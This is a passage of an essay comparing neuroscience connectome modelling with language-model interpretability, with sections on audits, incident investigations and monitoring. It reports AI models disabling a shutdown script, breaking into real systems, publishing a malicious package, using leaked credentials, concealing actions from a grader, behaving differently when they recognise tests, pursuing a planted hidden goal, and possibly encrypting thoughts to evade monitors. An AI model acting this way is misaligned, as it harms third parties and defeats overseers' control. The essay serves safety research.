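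The team also simulated the worm's wiring, taking the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and its sign from gene activity. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But the simulation's overall fit scored below 0, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average response for every pair. Fitting the signs and strengths to the measurements improved the agreement, but it remained poor.

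Part of the mismatch came from signals that bypass the wiring. A neuron named RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, but activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the simulation had predicted would stay quiet. Those responses shrank or disappeared in mutant worms with defective neuropeptide release. Another 53 pairs of neurons seemed to communicate only through neuropeptides. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* provides a draft map of these signals and describes the dense network they form.

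The experiment may exaggerate the mismatch somewhat. The worms were immobile and less active than normal, and the simulation relied on assumptions about timing. But the wired pairs that showed no response are a problem for the diagram regardless of those assumptions.

Worm models have since become more ambitious. BAAIWorm joins detailed simulated neurons to a three-dimensional body, but *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes it as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a digital copy of the whole nervous system.

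### A microprocessor as a test animal

In 2002, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) retells his argument. An engineer would trace the components and draw a circuit diagram, while a biologist would get a hundred radios, remove one part from each and record how the sound changed. The biologist's method identifies parts that matter without explaining how the radio works. The engineer's diagram is more useful, largely because engineers already know what common arrangements of components do. Nobody had comparable knowledge of the worm's neurons.

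In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a version of this thought experiment on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and reconstructed its 3,510 transistors and all their connections. The resulting simulation could run old video games and record the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours and applied standard methods from neuroscience.

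They already knew what a good explanation would contain. The processor reads an instruction, decodes it, and then does something such as adding the numbers in two small stores called registers. None of the methods came close to this account:

| Method | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Sort transistors by their connections | Several apparent types | The chip has only one physical type |
| Disable one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needed | They perform general steps such as addition |
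| Compare activity with screen brightness | Some transistors strongly tuned to brightness | The examples had no direct role in setting it |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms were by-products |
| Test which regions help to predict others | Some real influences | It missed an obvious one in *Pitfall* |
| Reduce all activity to six patterns | Matches with the clock and the read-write signal | Little insight into how the chip processes information |

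The test was somewhat harsh. The researchers simulated only the start of each game and used fairly simple versions of the methods. They write that disabling transistors would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which code was running, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them.

Circuit analysts can write a prompt that consists of one addition problem and look for types of feature they have seen before. They can also swap Texas features for California ones and predict the new output, which would be like changing the number in a chip's register and predicting the new sum.

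Engineering students learn how processors work, so the chip is also a poor example of something too complicated for people to understand. The students think mostly about registers and adders, each made of many transistors, and rarely about single transistors. Jonas and Kording's methods failed to find those intermediate parts. Supernodes are an attempt to find similar parts in a language model, and they help only if their boundaries are in the right places.

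### Explaining the training instead of the network

A trained network may have no such parts. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. They propose explaining networks by their architecture, learning rule and objective, and suggest that neuroscientists likewise ask how the brain learns to work.

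Their argument depends on how far a skill can be compressed. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three simple rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, and any such set leaves out a great deal. Knowledge of the everyday world may be even harder to compress. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, but nobody could work this out from a general principle.

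As with state capitals, though, a person can understand how a model looks up such facts without learning them all. Large networks can also behave more simply than their wiring suggests. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes an artificial network that has 5,000 neurons, and so 25 million possible connections, but its activity always stays within six dimensions. The researchers designed it that way, so it shows only that such simplicity is possible. Training produced a similar case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose representation of the number of characters in a line lies almost entirely within six dimensions.

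Explaining a network by its training has a weakness, because the same training can produce different mechanisms. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of part of the fruit fly's visual system with 45,669 neurons of 64 types. Its wiring came from real flies, but 734 numbers were unknown, such as the strength of a synapse between two given types. Training the model 50 times to detect motion in videos produced a variety of values for these numbers, even though the wiring and the task were the same.

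Together, the ten best versions still correctly predicted whether a cell type responds more to light or to darkness for all 32 types where experiments had settled the question. With the right wiring but random values for the unknown numbers, the model got these preferences largely right but did poorly on the direction of motion. With training but only a coarse version of the wiring, its predictions were poor. Knowing the objective therefore helped but couldn't replace knowing the circuit. Similarly, knowing that a language model learned to predict text doesn't reveal whether it reaches "Austin" by way of Texas.

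### Predictions from the fruit fly's wiring

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, published in 2024, maps the 139,255 neurons and roughly 50 million synapses of a female fruit fly. The strongest evidence that such a map can be useful comes from a very simple model. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 of the neurons and gave them all the same electrical properties. The voltage $v$ of each neuron follows

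$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{g - (v - v_{rest})}{T}$$

where $g$ is the input from other neurons, $v_{rest}$ is the resting voltage and $T$ sets how quickly the voltage changes. A neuron that reaches a threshold fires and resets. This changes the input to each neuron it connects to, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. Software that predicts each neuron's chemical transmitter supplies the sign. The researchers adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse.

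They used the model to study how a fly extends its proboscis, or feeding tube, when it tastes sugar. They activated 106 types of neuron one at a time in the model, then did the same in real flies with light:

| | Real flies extended the proboscis | Real flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 95% of the types, though always predicting "no extension" would have been right for 87%. More impressively, it found 10 of the 14 types that caused extension. Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this experiment. The wiring clearly mattered, because activating the sugar-sensing neurons always triggered the motor neuron that lifts the proboscis when the connection strengths were correct, but did so in only one of 100 simulations when they were shuffled.

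The model also predicted that one group of taste neurons would suppress feeding, and experiments showed that they did. This was surprising because earlier work had suggested that these neurons attract flies to weak salt. The model's mistakes mostly involved neurons that inhibit others or release modulators. Every simulated neuron is silent at rest, so inhibiting one has no effect unless something else is exciting it.

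A working simulation doesn't by itself give people an explanation they can follow. Shiu and colleagues also used their simulation to narrow a diagram of 127,400 neurons to a list that a person could study. They tested the 200 neurons that responded most to sugar and found 47 that could trigger the motor neuron. Silencing any one of 14 of these noticeably weakened the motor neuron's response.

People can sometimes work out a circuit's function from its wiring themselves. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) concluded from the connections of six cell types in the fly's visual system that these cells help the fly see shapes, probably by detecting the orientation of edges. This is a hypothesis for experiments to test, much like an interpretation of an attribution graph that no intervention has tested yet.

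### A simulated fly finds its way

Newer maps include the nerve cord, which carries signals between the brain and the body. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) used one of these maps to simulate 172,433 neurons with the settings from Shiu and colleagues' model. They placed the network in a virtual body without training it. Smells and approaching objects activated its sensory neurons, and its motor neurons moved the legs.

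The simulated fly reached 95% of the 32 odour sources in arenas with obstacles. When the researchers scrambled the wiring but kept the number and signs of each neuron's connections, it reached 18%. When they replayed its leg commands with the senses switched off, it reached 2%. The researchers had written the rules that link the network to the body, including how certain neurons affect turning, so some of the behaviour may come from those rules. But the scrambled network used the same rules, so they can't account for the difference between 95% and 18%.

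The team also tested 15 pathways with known functions outside the body, using criteria set in advance. Seven passed outright, four passed only with some added condition or uncertainty, and four failed. In one of the conditional cases, the signal from the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump reached the next neuron only after the researchers added an electrical link that exists in real flies but not in the map. The network's response to smells was also far too broad. Any odour activated about 68% of the cells involved in learning smells, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly, until the researchers cut the output of one class of neuron to 15% of its original strength.

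The same wiring can also do things that no fly does. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) keeps the fly's pattern of connections but trains the strength of each one, and the network learns to add numbers such as 38 and 45. If someone has retrained the strengths, then impressive behaviour from a connectome is weak evidence about the fly. Mineault (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* about the popular demonstrations that followed the release of a male fly's connectome. In several of them, a trained controller produced most of the behaviour.

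### Which failures carry over to language models

Most of the problems researchers had with the worm do not apply to a language model. Researchers with access to the model know the sign and exact value of every weight. They can record every activation, and no chemical carries signals outside the network. A worm's neurons respond differently from one trial to the next, but researchers can rerun a model on the same prompt with a single change. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that researchers can also measure and repeat a model's training, but notes that the field still has little agreement on its basic concepts.

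An attribution graph loses some of these advantages. Its error nodes resemble the worm's neuropeptides because they carry influence that the diagram can't explain. Attention resembles neuromodulation because it changes which parts of the model exchange information, and the standard graphs don't show why. But researchers can measure the size of each error and look up the attention pattern, while Randi and colleagues needed new techniques that took years to develop to detect the worm's missing signals.

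The failures on the microprocessor carry over to circuit explanations because researchers had complete data in both cases. Labelling a feature from the text that activates it can mislead, just as matching a transistor to screen brightness can. Suppressing a supernode and seeing the answer change is similar to disabling a transistor that one game needs. Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems that people already understand, as Olah did with a transcoder and a network that computes absolute values.

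The success of the fly models carries over only partly to language models. Predicting a fly's behaviour from its wiring is an achievement, but anyone can predict a language model's behaviour perfectly by running it. Analysts need to go further, as Shiu and colleagues did when they reduced the whole fly brain to the few neurons that matter for one response.

A wiring diagram is easier to understand if the system's parts work fairly independently. Engineers designed the microprocessor as separate modules, but evolution and training don't necessarily produce them. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* finds that, in a simplified model of the fly brain's activity, small groups of neurons operate largely on their own. Stimulating one group has little effect outside it, even though a short path connects almost any two neurons in the brain. Experiments on real flies still have to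 confirm this. If language models divide up in a similar way, a person could study one group at a time, however many connections the full diagram contains.

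## Reading everything or reading to answer a question

An analyst who reads exhaustively tries to account for every part of a model or graph. A question-driven analyst chooses a question first and examines only the parts relevant to it. In the Dallas study, which was question-driven, Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know whether Haiku works out the state before it names the capital. They could answer that without explaining most of the graph.

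The fifth premise is that safety requires reading everything. Whether it does depends on what people are trying to show. One well-tested example is enough to show that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, but showing that it contains none requires a claim about every part of the model and every input it might receive.

### The case for reading everything

testingthewaters quotes a 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues that compares interpretability to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped this would help people explain known safety problems, find new ones and perhaps anticipate problems in models that nobody had built yet. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Chris Olah and colleagues described how a complete list of features might help. Researchers could go through the list and check that no feature served to deceive or manipulate people, which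 would support a claim about the whole model.

The argument for reading everything is that it can reveal dangers nobody has thought of. An analyst who asks whether a model flatters its users may never notice that it also hides mistakes in the code it writes. A hidden goal is even harder to find, because it could affect the model through any part the analyst left unread.

Even a narrow question can require a full account of the model if the answer has to be certain. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* imagines a person who can look up any detail a question needs, but who must still show that nothing elsewhere in the model overrides the answer. The commenter concludes that certainty is impossible because nobody can take in that much detail. Even a less certain answer is hard to justify, because other parts of a model often compensate when researchers disable one part,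 and some attention heads work against the answer that the rest of the model supports.

Leo Gao of OpenAI, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, wrote that essay in 2025 to defend the goal of full understanding. Gao compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each test gives a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. A programmer who opens a debugger may quickly discover several wrong assumptions. Gao also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones. People who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

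Gao thinks the field can measure its progress towards this goal. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests anyone has devised, so researchers use weaker ones, on which they have made some progress. A well-known circuit from 2022 contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 in total. OpenAI's sparse models need only about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviour of similar complexity, though Gao admits that a model built to be readable is easier to explain than an existing one. Gao's next target is a readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, whose recurring patterns might help researchers build a readable GPT-2. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible.

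These are good reasons to pursue full understanding, but they don't show that safety requires it. Even with a debugger, programmers mostly step through the part of a program that misbehaves, so they are still reading to answer a question.

Exhaustive reading would also be a huge job. At one minute each, labelling the 30 million features in Haiku's transcoder would take 500,000 hours, or 250 working years. A large company could pay for that, and language models could do it much faster. But 30 million features form about 450 trillion pairs, and a list of labels doesn't show which pairs interact. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that the goal itself is contradictory, because researchers want a description of a huge model that is both highly detailed and short enough for people to grasp. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are readable, the labels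 will be easier to write, but the description won't be much shorter.

### Why two laboratories changed course

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 debate, one participant was already arguing that existing work explained too little of models' performance to suggest that full reverse engineering was near.

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had stopped aiming to fully reverse-engineer models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) writes that ambitious work, including the team's own, had made disappointing progress. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, large models acting as agents and reasoning at length. Meanwhile, models had become capable enough for researchers to study many safety questions directly.

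The team now starts from a safety goal and picks a proxy task, a measurable problem where success would be evidence of progress towards that goal. It tries simple methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and uses complicated ones only if those fail.

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders contributed a lot to this. It spent much of 2024 on them, judging its progress by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity with few features. It learned much more when it tried them on practical tasks. The team had expected classifiers built from sparse features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they generally didn't. Sparse autoencoders were good, however, at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features for whether a model knows facts about a person or place. This gives some support to the exhaustive view, since a reader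 with a fixed question would not have searched for those features.

One of the team's main examples is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it had become better at recognising them as tests. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activity that represented this recognition and subtracted it while the model ran, a technique called steering. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%, and it could be higher still without any recognition, since steering removed only part of it. The result didn't depend on tracing a circuit, and Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) uses it as an example of a simple method that worked better than complex ones.

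In another case, the researchers didn't need to look inside the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished solving maths problems, even when the prompt asked it not to resist. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied.

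DeepMind's team still sees some value in full understanding. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they accept that ambitious work might succeed with more time, don't ask anyone to stop it, and say they would welcome a complicated method that demonstrably works. But in an interview quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, Nanda sees no realistic prospect of understanding a model well enough to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

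Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, while Anthropic was already running production monitors based on tools that translate model activity into text.

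The change was also a response to newer models. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. People who rely on that reasoning may therefore miss more. Models had also caused real incidents that needed explaining. Lindsey doesn't consider the new monitors reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and the team still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

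Critics worry about what such changes leave out. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that researchers who judge interpretability by task scores compare it with methods that need fewer resources and never look inside the model, and then keep whatever scores well, whether or not it teaches anyone how the model works. A commenter on DeepMind's post adds that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their discoveries would change the world. The post concedes that undirected research may produce the most important insights, but predicts that too many researchers will choose it because they enjoy it.

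The two decisions show where experienced researchers expect useful results soon. They are much weaker evidence about whether exhaustive reading is possible or whether safety will eventually require it.

### A model with a planted goal

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends auditing games as a test of understanding. In an auditing game, one group of researchers gives a model a secret goal, and others try to find it.

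In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model on text describing the biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those biases. The model also exploited biases that the text described but the second stage had not rewarded, so it had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing reward models.

Four teams had three days to look for worrying behaviour and its cause. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it did not find the goal. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke odd behaviour.

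The game shows that people can find a hidden goal in a few days without reading the whole model. It doesn't show how much interpretability contributed, because the three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights. They could find documents describing the biases by searching that data for mentions of reward models. If a model picked up a goal by accident, its training data might contain no such documents. The teams also had good reason to suspect that there was something to find, unlike most people who audit a new model.

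Lindsey and colleagues later traced circuits in a model with this goal. They knew how the model had acquired the goal, so they could look for features related to reward-model biases. One such feature was active in all 100 dialogue contexts they checked, including ones where no bias was relevant. This suggests that training had tied the goal to the model's role as an assistant rather than to particular opportunities to act on it. Suppressing the bias features cut the rate of one unwanted behaviour from about 48% to 12%.

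That is strong evidence that the features help cause the behaviour. The remaining 12% could come from features the researchers missed or from a route that doesn't use the bias features. An engineer trying to remove the hidden goal would need to know which, though it hardly matters for establishing that the model has one.

### Investigating real incidents

In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

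Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic's first report largely took this at face value. The later investigation asked whether the model's actions fitted that belief. Most of the evidence came from experiments on its behaviour:

- The researchers restarted the model partway through the incident with altered evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect on its actions, and it stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
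- Other copies of Mythos 5 saw individual results from the incident without the preceding context. They were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.
- In follow-up questions, the model was more willing to admit possible harm if the researchers told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

Interpretability added less. It "weakly suggested" that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state justified. It also weakly suggested that an internal research model in another incident had rationalised the evidence so that it could continue. Anthropic searched the training data for the source of this biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The investigation therefore explained fairly well what the model did and under what conditions, but much less well how it came to behave that way.

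The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem with the same model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise's scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the incident by recreating the exercise, changing it and asking the model questions. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. These experiments showed, without any map of the model's internal computation, that its justifications were unreliable.

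Looking inside a model is most useful when its written output leaves something out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from the program grading it, but mentioned none of this in its written notes. In another case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. A tool that translates activity into text suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led researchers to faulty training examples that paired English prompts with answers in other languages. These examples were evidence that the tool's reading was right, and researchers could check them without relying on the tool.

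The Mythos 5 incidents also support the worry about questions fixed in advance. Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misalignment this severe. They had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope.

Reading everything might not have given a warning either. According to Anthropic, the two underlying problems, biased reasoning and recklessness, were already known from earlier models. The testers lacked a situation that brought these problems out so strongly. A complete list of features might have included some for rationalising evidence, but the testers would still have had to work out which of countless situations would activate those features and lead to an attack.

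### Choosing what to read closely

If nobody can read everything, people need a way to decide what to read. In triage, detectors that use little compute check every case and pass a small number to slower, more careful readers.

Anthropic searched for further incidents this way. A first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. One person reading a single attribution graph for each flagged transcript, at one to two hours per graph, would have needed 4,600 to 9,200 working years.

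A detector can also work on a model's internal activity. Probes, for example, can detect signs there that a request is harmful. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda calls probes a simple, boring technique that works. A probe takes very little compute compared with running the model, so a company can apply one to every conversation.

Dangerous cases are rare, so most of what a detector flags will be harmless. If a share $p$ of cases is dangerous, and the detector flags a share $r$ of dangerous cases and a share $f$ of harmless ones, the share of flagged cases that are dangerous is

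$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

Suppose 10 in a million cases are dangerous, and a detector flags 90% of them and 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million cases, it flags 9 dangerous ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged cases are dangerous. An analyst would need about six months to a year to read one graph per flagged case. If a second detector checks the flagged cases, catching 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones, about 18 cases remain, 8 of them dangerous. One person could read those graphs in a week, but the two detectors together would miss two of the ten dangerous cases.

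That calculation assumes that the detectors make unrelated mistakes, which isn't always true. Anthropic tried a new set of monitors that read the model's written reasoning. They caught two of the three main incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A second monitor reading the same text could easily make the same mistake, but a probe on the model's activity might avoid it, which is one reason Lindsey's team is working on such monitors.

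A search can also miss cases before any detector runs on them. Anthropic's original search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. An AI agent that helped find these transcripts overlooked another set, which contained the fourth incident. The researchers found that set only while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator.

The larger search found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but four is a small number. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still catch all four about 5% of the time, since $0.47^4 \approx 0.05$. Anthropic had also already studied those four, so they are not a fair sample of undiscovered incidents.

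### Finding, explaining and ruling out

The two kinds of reading differ most in the claims they can support:

| Claim | Question-driven reading | Exhaustive reading |
|---|---|---|
| The model has this problem | Enough, if an experiment confirms it | Enough, but much slower. It may also reveal problems nobody asked about |
| This mechanism causes the problem | Often enough for the cases studied, though the analyst may miss a second route | Better, if the features match the model's own computation |
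| The model has no such problem | Not enough, because it covers only the parts and inputs examined | Enough only if it covers the whole computation on every relevant input |

Current tools can't meet the condition in the last cell. An analyst could explain every feature in an attribution graph and still know nothing about its error nodes, and the graph covers only one token of one answer. A dangerous goal might also depend on a combination of features that look harmless individually, so reading a complete list of features would not reveal it unless the analyst also checked how the features combine.

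Human reading is only one way to get the complete coverage that a guarantee requires. Gross and colleagues' most thorough proof tested a small model on every possible input, without explaining how the model worked. A large language model has far too many possible inputs for this. A short proof would need some insight into the model's structure, but a machine could still do most of the checking.

Most safety work doesn't aim for a guarantee. Nanda wants a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence, and Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated from the internet. An engineer can cut off internet access without understanding any of the model's features. On this view of safety, the fifth premise is false, because people can greatly reduce the risk with partial readings and with safeguards that require no reading.

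The premise is more plausible for a model that deliberately hides what it is doing. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggests that such a model might encrypt its thoughts and pass every test until it was too late to stop it. An analyst looking for a known sign of deception would then find nothing. An analyst trying to account for the whole computation might not be able to read the encrypted part either, but would at least see that something remained unexplained. At present this would be a weak warning, because attribution graphs leave part of the computation unexplained even when a model is only naming a state capital.
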